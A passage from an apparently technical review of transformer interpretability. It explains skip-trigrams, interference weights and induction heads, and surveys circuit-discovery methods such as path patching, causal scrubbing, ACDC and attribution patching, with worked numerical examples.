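The tables also predict mistakes. Suppose a head helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The source token in both phrases is "keep", and the OV circuit raises logits based only on the source token. The current token, "in" or "at", affects only how much attention "keep" receives. The head therefore also raises the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at".

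Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to the logit of "bay" when it attends to "keep" with full weight. If "in" puts half of its attention on "keep", the head adds 2 to "mind" and 1.5 to "bay". If "at" puts 40% there, the head adds 1.6 and 1.2. The ratio is 4 to 3 in both cases, so a head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights. They thought the trade was probably worthwhile for the model overall, but did not measure how much the errors worsen its predictions.

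Other paths can partly correct the error. The direct path from "at" can raise the logit of "bay", but it will do so whether or not "keep" appeared earlier. A second head can fix the problem completely if one head attends to "keep" only from "in" and the other only from "at". *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* points out that this solution fails when more skip-trigrams share a source token than there are heads. A bug in one head's tables therefore predicts an error in that head's output, which may or may not appear in the model's final output.

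### What a list of skip-trigrams leaves out

Attention weights in a one-layer model have to add up to one, so if one token gets more attention, the others get less. The strength of a skip-trigram therefore depends on the other tokens in the context, and the model is not quite a list of skip-trigrams with fixed strengths.

Suppose "keep" has an attention score of 3 and ten other tokens have scores of 0. The softmax gives "keep" 67% of the attention. Adding a token with a score of 5 reduces that share to 11%, and the effect of "keep" on "mind" drops by the same factor, even if the new token has no direct effect on any logit. A model could use this to switch off a whole set of skip-trigrams in certain kinds of text. A list of skip-trigrams with fixed strengths can't represent this, because each token's contribution would be the same whatever else was in the text.

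Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all the source tokens. The path expansion is still exact, because it uses the actual pattern. But a source token's entry in the score table doesn't determine how much attention it gets, because that also depends on which other source tokens are present. Scores are also hard to compare between different current tokens, since adding the same number to all of a current token's scores leaves its pattern unchanged.

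With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, and a layer of 12 heads has 24 tables. Nobody needs to store them in full, because each head passes everything through 64 numbers. Its OV table is therefore the product of a 50,000 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 50,000 matrix, which together have 6.4 million entries. Multiplying the two in the opposite order gives a 64 × 64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the copying measure takes little compute.

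This helps a computer more than a reader. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of one-layer models to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. How such a model works is clear, but it contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

### Large weights that don't matter

The obvious way to deal with such large tables is to look at the biggest entries. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested how well this works. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, an MLP layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a stream 256 numbers wide. They left out normalisation so that the paths would be exact products of matrices. They also replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to reproduce the MLP's output using units that are easier to interpret. Writing out all the virtual weights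 increased the number of parameters from 2.9 million to about 331 million.

In one of their examples, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", although no single path ranks "E" first. The direct path ranks " Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that scores fairly well on all three. Elhage and colleagues had argued that each path could be understood independently. Their arithmetic holds here, since the contributions add up, but someone reading any one path alone would predict the wrong token.

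The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight, meaning a virtual weight that is useless or harmful. Such weights arise because thousands of tokens must share a narrow stream. With three tokens and a stream of two numbers, for example, the most even arrangement places the embeddings 120 degrees apart. If the unembedding uses the same three directions, each token raises its own logit by 1 and lowers the other two by 0.5. No choice of matrices can keep the 1s and make all the unwanted effects zero, because that would require three independent rows, and a product that passes through two numbers has at most two.

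To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each virtual weight changes the model's output probabilities on real text. By this measure, the "utions" weight is about a thousand times weaker than the most important weights from "IN". Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the smallest effects raised the loss (the model's average prediction error) by about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by just under 0.1. Choosing which weights to remove by their size instead raised the loss far more.

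In a random sample, 48% of the virtual weights improved the model's predictions on average, although many of these improvements were tiny. Turner and colleagues estimate that tens of millions of weights would still need to be interpreted, in a model with fewer than three million parameters. They suspect that finding better units than tokens and transcoder features matters more than finding better ways to rank the weights.

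Some large weights make sense. For example, a feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on Chinese punctuation and on the bytes that begin Chinese characters. So the skip-trigrams that Elhage and colleagues found by searching for large entries may well be real, but the size of an entry is not enough to show it. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the problem central to explaining a model in general instead of on one example. They studied attribution graphs, which cover a single prompt at a time, mainly to avoid it.

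### Measuring paths by length

In deeper models, the number of paths also becomes a problem. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13¹² attention paths (about 2.3 × 10¹³). Only 144 of them go through exactly one head and 9,504 go through exactly two, while about 94% go through at least ten.

Even in a two-layer model, the 144 virtual heads might matter together if none of them matters much alone. Elhage and colleagues wanted to check this by ablating all of them at once. A virtual head isn't a separate component whose output we can set to zero, and calculating every path separately would be very slow. Instead, they found a way to remove all paths above a chosen length by running the model several times:

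1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. This includes paths through one head.
4. Repeat step 3. Each repetition allows paths through one more head.

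In the earlier example with stream values 1, 2 and 4, the second run gives 4 at token 3. Head 1 would have added 1 there and head 2 would have added 2, so the third run gives 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. In the third run, the stream includes head 1's output, so head 2 reads 1.5 from token 1 instead of 1, and its saved output is 3. The fourth run gives 4 + 1 + 3 = 8, which matches the full model, so the virtual head contributes 8 - 7 = 1.

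The method needs only 14 runs for a 12-layer model, even though the model has trillions of paths. The researchers recorded the loss after each run and took the differences between successive runs. Each difference measures how much the paths of one length change the loss when all the shorter paths are already present. Because loss isn't a linear function of the logits, this change could be larger or smaller if the paths were added in another order.

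In the two-layer model, adding the virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly. Most of the improvement over the direct path came from single heads, mainly those in the second layer. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that their small models relied mostly on paths through one head.

Elhage and colleagues' measure of virtual weights had also shown no significant virtual heads in this model, but they later found a bug in the code behind that diagram. The corrected version shows more interaction between heads than they had thought. The bug did not affect their other results, including the ablation. But the ablation tested only one small model, and they expected that virtual heads might be more important in larger models, which have many more of them.

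The ablation also does not remove the first layer's influence on where the second layer attends, because every run uses attention patterns saved from the full model.

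## Induction heads and the paths that set attention, 2021 to 2022

In a two-layer model, the first layer helps set the second layer's attention patterns, so an earlier head can change the output by changing where a later head attends. Even a complete list of the paths from tokens to logits would omit this influence.

Elhage and colleagues distinguished three ways for an earlier head to affect a later one. In Q-composition, the later head's query matrix reads what the earlier head added to the residual stream. In K-composition, the key matrix reads it, and in V-composition, the value matrix does. The same two heads can compose in more than one way.

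V-composition produces the virtual attention heads described earlier, because two movements of information in a row combine into one. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a path of this kind, because the earlier head's output only helps set the weight by which the later head scales whatever it moves.

### Expanding the attention scores

The attention scores have an expansion of their own. If we leave out position vectors, the normalisation scale and the division by the square root of 64, the score for current position i and source position j is

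score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

For a second-layer head, each x is the stream after the first layer, which is the token's embedding e plus the output of every first-layer head. Substituting this sum on both sides gives four kinds of term:

| Query side | Key side | Term | Number with 12 first-layer heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Embedding | e_iᵀ W_QK e_j | 1 |
| Head g (Q-composition) | Embedding | g_iᵀ W_QK e_j | 12 |
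| Embedding | Head g (K-composition) | e_iᵀ W_QK g_j | 12 |
| Head g (Q-composition) | Head k (K-composition) | g_iᵀ W_QK k_j | 144 |

Each second-layer head therefore has 169 terms in its score. In a third layer, each side would be a sum of 169 paths, and every head's score would have 28,561 terms.

Elhage and colleagues write each term as A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. A_q describes how query-side information moved between positions, A_k does the same for the key side, and W determines the score from the two tokens where the paths began.

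Because the score is bilinear, paths contribute to it in pairs. Suppose the stream holds single numbers and W_QK is 1. On the query side, the embedding contributes 1 and a first-layer head contributes 2. On the key side, the embedding contributes 3 and the head contributes 1. The score is

(1 + 2)(3 + 1) = 3 + 1 + 6 + 2 = 12

Removing the head from the query side lowers the score by 8, and removing it from the key side lowers it by 3. Removing it from both lowers the score by 9 rather than 8 + 3 = 11, because that sum counts the last term, 2 × 1, twice.

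The terms add up to the score, but because of the softmax, we can't divide the attention weight among them. Suppose two positions both have a score of 0, so each gets 50% of the attention. A term that adds 2 to the first position's score raises its share to 88%. A second term that also adds 2 raises it only to 98%. The two terms are equal, but whichever we add first seems to matter almost four times as much.

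### How an induction head works

In the small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, composition seemed to serve mainly to form induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. After "A B … A", it predicts B.

A one-layer model can't do this for arbitrary tokens. Its attention score depends only on the current token and the source token, so the score for B can't depend on whether A came before it. The copying heads described earlier have to rely on learned statistics about which tokens plausibly follow which.

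Take a text that contains the name "Dursley", which one tokeniser splits into " D", "urs" and "ley". Later in the text, the model has just read "Durs" and must predict the next token. Two heads in different layers produce the answer:

1. At the first "ley", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and adds a vector to the stream that identifies it as "urs".
2. At the second "urs", the induction head in the second layer forms its query from the embedding of "urs". Its key at "ley" comes from the vector that the first-layer head added, so the two match and the head attends to "ley".
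3. The head's OV circuit reads the embedding of "ley" and raises the logit of "ley".

The key at the position of "ley" therefore identifies the token before it, while the value there identifies "ley" itself.

The match corresponds to one K-composition term in the expanded score:

Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ W, with W = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_prev W_E

Id keeps the query-side information at the current position. A^prev is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, so the key-side information comes from one position before the source. W_prev is that head's W_OV matrix, and W compares the two tokens. If W gives matching tokens high scores, the induction head attends to positions whose preceding token is the same as the current one.

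Suppose the text is a start token followed by A, B, C and A, and W gives 4 for a match and 0 otherwise. At the last position, the current token is A. Only B has A directly before it, so B scores 4 and the other four positions score 0. The softmax gives B 93% of the attention.

Replacing the first A with D removes the match, and B's share falls to 20%. If the attention patterns were frozen, B would keep its 93% and the head would still predict B. The frozen expansion correctly shows that the prediction came from B through the induction head, but it omits the role of the first A and the previous-token head in directing attention to B. Elhage and colleagues point out that anyone who overlooked the K-composition would completely misunderstand what the previous-token head does.

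*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) notes that this term is only one of many, and that the weights have to suppress the others for it to dominate. Other terms can make the match more precise. Elhage and colleagues found two-layer models with a head that attends slightly further back than the previous token. They suggested that this allows a term in which the query carries the previous token and the key carries the token two positions back, so the induction head also compares an earlier token.

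GPT-2 seems to have a second kind of induction head that uses Q-composition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a head in an earlier layer that attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their position vectors to the current position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one in its query, so it attends to the token after the previous copy.

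The 2021 models couldn't easily do this because they kept position vectors out of the residual stream. However, *induction heads illustrated* notes that transformers seem able to recover positions on their own, so the second mechanism may not be impossible in such models.

### Tests in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues tested their account of induction heads in two ways. In the first test, they gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The proposed induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Statistics about which words usually follow which don't help on such text, so this is good evidence that the heads respond to repetition itself, though it doesn't show how they find the right position.

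The researchers tested this account by examining the weights. If it is right, W should match tokens with themselves, and the OV circuit should copy tokens. Both matrices should then have mostly positive eigenvalues, and in every induction head they did, to an extreme degree. As with the one-layer models, positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of matching or copying but not proof.

They had first noticed these heads because the heads had strong K-composition, so they considered whether this test was circular. They argued that it wasn't, because strong K-composition alone gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues.

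However, the bug mentioned earlier affected their measure of composition. For K-composition, they meant to divide the size of W_QK W_g, where W_g is the earlier head's W_OV matrix, by the sizes of the two matrices. To save time, their code changed the order of the smaller matrices in this product, which preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the size. For example, let M have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and let N have rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Both MN and NM have only zero eigenvalues, but MN has size 1 and NM has size 0.

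The code had instead measured how much a later head's query used the same part of the stream that an earlier head wrote to. Induction heads should score highly on this, because their queries must match what the previous-token head wrote. The measure therefore highlighted induction and filtered out other kinds of composition. It also made the choice of heads less independent of the eigenvalue test than the researchers had thought, although it didn't favour positive eigenvalues over negative ones.

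The original diagram showed only K-composition with a single first-layer head. That connection is just as important in the corrected diagram, but two of the induction heads also rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. These heads therefore did more than match on one previous token.

### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They couldn't trace the weights through MLP layers, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On repeated random tokens, an induction head must attend to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token, and it must raise the logits of the tokens it attends to.

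"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) examined whether induction heads produce most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict later tokens better than earlier ones. It measured this ability as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) to about 0.4. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

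Induction heads appeared in the same short window of training in which in-context learning improved. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. This evidence is only correlational. Heads in different layers may start to compose in many ways at once, and another kind of composition could account for much of the improvement. The timing is also less precise for the larger models, which had only about 15 training snapshots.

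To test the connection, they changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head's key is a mixture of the keys for the current and previous tokens:

new k_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. The mixture supplies what a previous-token head normally would, so induction needs only one layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This suggests that induction is enough to produce the jump in small models, but larger models may also have other mechanisms.

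The strongest evidence came from ablating heads one at a time, which suggested that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models comes from induction heads. The researchers set a head's output to zero while keeping every attention pattern from the normal run. In an attention-only model, this removes exactly the logit paths through that head. It leaves Q- and K-composition in place, so a previous-token head can look unimportant even if the induction heads depend on it.

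They had no ablations for the larger models. They graded their evidence as follows:

| Models | Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | They contribute most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention-only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model could do more than copy. One attended to the matching words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type in a made-up task where each line had a label, such as 0 for a month and an animal or 3 for a colour and a fruit. Both heads also passed the test on random tokens. These examples show that induction heads can match similar things as well as identical ones, but not how much of the model's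 in-context learning depends on induction heads.

Later ablations in larger models support a narrower claim. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that ablating the induction heads that copy individual tokens leaves language models unable to copy text word for word. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) measures few-shot learning in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. In few-shot learning, a model infers a task from several examples in the prompt.

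Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task, rather than on induction heads. Some heads score highly as both types, so Yin and Steinhardt also ablated induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in the models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using "in-context learning" for two abilities.

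### How complete is the simple account?

The eigenvalue test shows that an induction head's weights contain the right term, but the other 168 terms in its score might matter too. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described one way to check this in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He and his colleagues replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. They then measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating each head they avoided by using the idealised scores instead.

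Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule put attention on the first token and on whatever had followed an earlier copy of the current token, which recovered roughly 65%. Adding two-token matches to the rule recovered another 10%. This test checks where a head attends, but not which inputs its queries and keys come from.

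Chan and colleagues (2022) tested the inputs directly in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. Causal scrubbing, introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, treats a hypothesis about a model as a list of activations that shouldn't matter. The experimenter replaces those activations with ones from another text. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour stays the same.

The experiments used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, two of which were induction heads. They measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to help. The accounts recovered less of the loss when all tokens were included. The normal loss was 0.160. Running the induction heads on an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. An account that restored the loss to 0.160 would score 100%, and one that left it at 0.213 would score 0%.

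The simple account says that an induction head's queries and values come only from token embeddings, and that its keys come only from what the previous-token head copies from the previous token. When Chan and colleagues replaced all other inputs, the account recovered 35% of the loss. They then refined it in several steps:

| Account | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
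| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the typical effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Keep four first-layer heads fully intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Change account 2 to treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
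| 5. Add a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple account was weakest on the queries. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way without moving information between positions. Chan and colleagues suggested that the induction heads' weights adapt to this change. The first refinement took the first-layer attention patterns from the unrelated text, so the induction heads could use the first-layer heads' usual behavior but not their response to a particular text. This alone raised the total from 35% to 62%.

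In the expansion, these effects appear as many extra terms with heads on the query side, the key side or both. Much of their contribution still comes from comparing the current token with the one before the source, using altered versions of their embeddings. The expansion can therefore have many terms even when there are only a few mechanisms.

The second refinement let the head compare more than one token, in line with Scherlis's replacement test and the corrected composition diagram. The third recovered the most but explained less, because it left four heads running normally without describing what they do. One was the previous-token head, and the other three often attended to every earlier copy of the current token. In the first layer, all copies of a token have the same value vector, so attending to any of them gives the same result as attending to the current token. The fourth account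 used this fact and recovered 86% with a more specific claim.

The last refinement dealt with cases where the previous-token head did not attend to the previous token. In "I've", for instance, the tokeniser had split the apostrophe into two tokens, and the head skipped them to attend from "ve" to "I". Chan and colleagues marked such cases with a rule that looks for certain quotation marks, "a" or "an" just before the current token, or a full stop or "to" as the current token. They called the rule clearly somewhat wrong, but it raised the total to 89%.

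## Testing paths by intervention in full models, 2022 to 2025

Activation patching doesn't need the layers to be linear, so it still works in a model like GPT-2 small, whose output can't be written as a sum over paths because of its MLP layers and normalisation. The factorised graph is still exact in such a model, and researchers can replace the value passing along one of its edges with the value from another prompt, leave the rest alone and measure how much the output changes.

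### Path patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Alice". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

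The method also needs a counterfactual prompt, which lacks the information under study. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in "Carol and Dan went to the store. Emma gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name repeats, so nothing singles out one name as the answer. To measure how a head h affects a later component r, they ran the model four times:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save every activation.
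2. Run it on the Alice prompt and save every activation.
3. Run it on the Alice prompt again, but give h its output from step 1 and hold every other head at its output from step 2. Let the MLP layers and normalisation recompute. Save the query, key or value that r would now have.
4. Run it on the Alice prompt once more with r's query, key or value set to the saved one. Let everything after r recompute, and compare the logit difference with the original.

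If r is the final residual stream, the result is the direct effect of h on the logits. Step 3 blocks every route from h to r through another head, but not routes that pass only through MLP layers. This definition of direct effect is looser than the earlier one, which holds all later components fixed.

For example, suppose h writes 2 on the Alice prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. A later head writes three times h's output, or 6, and the logit difference is the sum of the two, 8. Ordinary patching of h lowers the logit difference to 0. Path patching from h to the logits holds the later head at 6, so the logit difference falls only to 6. The direct path therefore accounts for 2 of the 8, and the path through the later head for 6.

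### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They looked for heads with large direct effects on the logits, then for the heads that feed those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Attention in the Alice prompt | What the group feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | From "went" to the first "Bob" | Keys of the induction heads |
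| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | From the second "Bob" to the first | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction heads | 4 | From the second "Bob" to "went" | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | From the final "to" to the second "Bob" | Queries of the name movers |
| Name movers | 3 | From the final "to" to "Alice" | Logits, raising "Alice" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | From the final "to" to "Alice" | Logits, lowering "Alice" |
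| Backup name movers | 8 | Varies | Logits, mostly when the name movers are missing |

S stands for subject, which is "Bob" here. Three of the duplicate-token and induction heads have less clear attention patterns and mainly affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

The circuit detects that "Bob" occurs twice, shifts the name movers' attention away from it and copies the remaining name. It uses Q-, K- and V-composition. If the attention patterns were frozen, the paths to the logits would show the name movers copying "Alice" but not how the S-inhibition heads directed their attention to that name. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) later recovered the three main kinds of connection between heads, each in the right branch, without patching.

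Wang and colleagues checked that the name movers copy names in general by multiplying a name's stream vector by each head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. The name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time for the name movers and less than 20% of the time for an average head.

They also tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass on by replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered prompts. When the position information pointed to the first "Alice" instead of the first "Bob", the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "Bob" had a higher logit than "Alice". Swapping only the information about which name repeats lowered the difference to 1.77, and swapping both lowered it to −3.16. These heads therefore mostly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, rather than which name it was.

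The pointer comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. In the two-layer models, induction heads copied the token they attended to, but here they mainly contribute a position. A head can therefore pass the standard induction test on repeated random tokens and still have a different function in a particular circuit.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit on its own by replacing the output of every other head with its average over three-name prompts built from the same template, while leaving the MLP layers intact. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together destroyed the model's ability to do the task, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

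They set three criteria. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, F(C) is that of the circuit, and K is a set of heads to remove from both.

| Criterion | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | The gap is 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of 3.56 |
| Completeness | F(C without K) stays close to F(M without K) for every K | Gaps are small for random sets and whole groups, but reach 3.09 for sets found by a search |
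| Minimality | For every head, there is some K after whose removal the head still matters | Every head changes the logit difference by at least 1% of 3.56 |

Completeness is the hardest criterion to meet, and the circuit failed it. Removing the same heads from the circuit and the model can leave a gap of 3.09 between their logit differences, which is almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. The sets of heads that caused this combined members of several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of the sets.

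A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. A simpler 13-head circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, left a gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. But removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was much less complete. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical routes, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing just one of them is perfectly faithful, but if that route is removed from both the circuit and the model, only the model can still produce the answer.

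If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating "Alice" as well should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Alice had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "Bob" a third time instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Alice", which the analysis of the original prompts didn't cover.

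### Testing many paths at once

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching from one sending head to any set of paths. The researcher lists the paths that should matter. In the tree, where each path has its own copy of the input, those paths receive the original prompt and all others receive a counterfactual one. The score compares the average size of the resulting change with the change when every path under study receives the counterfactual prompt:

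proportion explained = 1 − (change with the listed paths intact) / (change with none intact)

They applied this to induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model, using the change in loss at each token. The simple account explained 28.2%. Allowing for other first-layer heads and for matches on several tokens raised this to 55.2%. They then examined the tokens where the account still failed and found that one induction head also raised the probability of tokens just because they had appeared earlier, whatever preceded them. Adding the paths for this effect raised the score to 73.5%.

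Their score uses the absolute error on each example, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. Suppose a circuit's logit difference is 2 too high on one prompt and 2 too low on another. The average error is 0, but the average absolute error is 2. Wang and colleagues compared averages, so their faithfulness score of 87% could hide such errors.

A high proportion explained shows only that the listed paths are sufficient. If nine identical components determine an answer by majority vote, any five of them explain it completely. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a similar example as a limitation of their method.

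### The greater-than circuit

Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads in the indirect-object circuit. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used path patching on a task where MLP layers perform the central step. In prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should predict a number above 32. On average, the model gave valid years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

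The counterfactual prompts replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01. If the original start year ended in 32, a component that normally makes years above 32 more likely then makes all years above 01 more likely, including many wrong ones.

MLP layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) and one attention head had the largest direct effects on the logits. But an MLP layer has no access to other positions, so something else must bring it the start year. Hanna and colleagues searched for the source by patching longer paths. For instance, to find what acts through MLP 10, they patched two routes from a component to the logits at the same time, one through MLP 10 only and the other through MLP 10 and then MLP 11.

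The search identified seven heads that attend to the start year and copy it to the last position. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the logits of later years. MLP 11 mainly raises the logits of roughly the first 50 years after the start year, which fits the usual length of a war.

The probability difference was 72.7 points, about 89% of the full model's, when only the circuit's paths received the original prompt, and −36.6 points when only the rest of the model received it. The circuit is therefore mostly sufficient for the task, and the model can't do the task without it. But path patching treats each MLP layer as a single unit, so it shows where the comparison happens but not how the neurons carry it out.

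### Automatic search

Finding these circuits by hand took many experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards through the graph:

1. Start with every edge in place and visit the components from the output to the embedding.
2. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace what passes along it with its value on a counterfactual prompt.
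3. If this makes the output differ from the full model's by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

With G for the full model, H for the current graph and τ for the threshold, ACDC removes an edge if

KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ

On the greater-than task, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand. (GPT-2 small has so many edges here, instead of 325, because each head is a separate node with separate inputs for its queries, keys and values.)

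ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, it found the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used counterfactual values. On the indirect-object task, it found the negative name movers only at very low thresholds.

The order of removal can also matter. If two routes are redundant, ACDC can remove the first without harm but must then keep the second, so the final graph shows no sign of the first.

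ACDC also needs a new run of the model for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate called edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ is u's output on the original prompt and z′ᵤ is its output on the counterfactual one. L is a loss, such as the negative logit difference, and ∇ᵥL is its gradient with respect to v's input on the original prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all the edges, and the edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit. The estimate treats everything after the edge as linear, much like freezing the multipliers in earlier sections.

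EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, but its scores were poor estimates of real patching scores. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the two sets of scores had an R² of only 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

Part of the problem is that the gradient can be zero even when the full change matters. Suppose L = max(0, x), with x = −1 on the original prompt and x = 2 on the counterfactual one. Patching raises L from 0 to 2. At −1 the gradient is 0, so EAP gives a score of 3 × 0 = 0.

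Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. If e and e′ are the token embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts, their EAP-IG score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1 to m

IG stands for integrated gradients, an older method for scoring input tokens. They used m = 5, which in the example gives x the values 1.4, 0.8, 0.2, −0.4 and −1. The gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the other two, so the average is 0.6 and the score is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, close to the true change of 2.

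Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small, in which they count 32,491 edges. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered nothing until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer too low. EAP-IG kept this edge and did much better. But on the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's logit difference, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 80%.

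They also showed why similarity to a known circuit is a weak test. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category shared many components (an overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical). The category circuit recovered 61% of the model's performance on capitals, but the capital circuit recovered only 20% on categories. A circuit can share many edges with another and still perform poorly on the other's task because it lacks a few important ones. Conmy and colleagues and Syed and colleagues had both relied partly on overlap with hand-found circuits, which may contain mistakes.

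### Scoring whole paths

An edge score combines the effects of all the paths that use the edge. If we change what MLP 0 sends to MLP 1, MLP 1's new output can reach the logits by many routes. *IPE* (Isolating Path Effects; Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) instead follows a change along one path from the embedding to the logits.

To remove a path, they first subtract the embedding from the input of the path's first component and compute how much the component's output changes. They apply only this change to the input of the next component on the path, and so on. For a component f with normal input x, a change Δ in the input produces an outgoing change of

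f(x + Δ) − f(x)

No other component receives the change. To replace the path instead of removing it, they start with the difference between the counterfactual and original embeddings.

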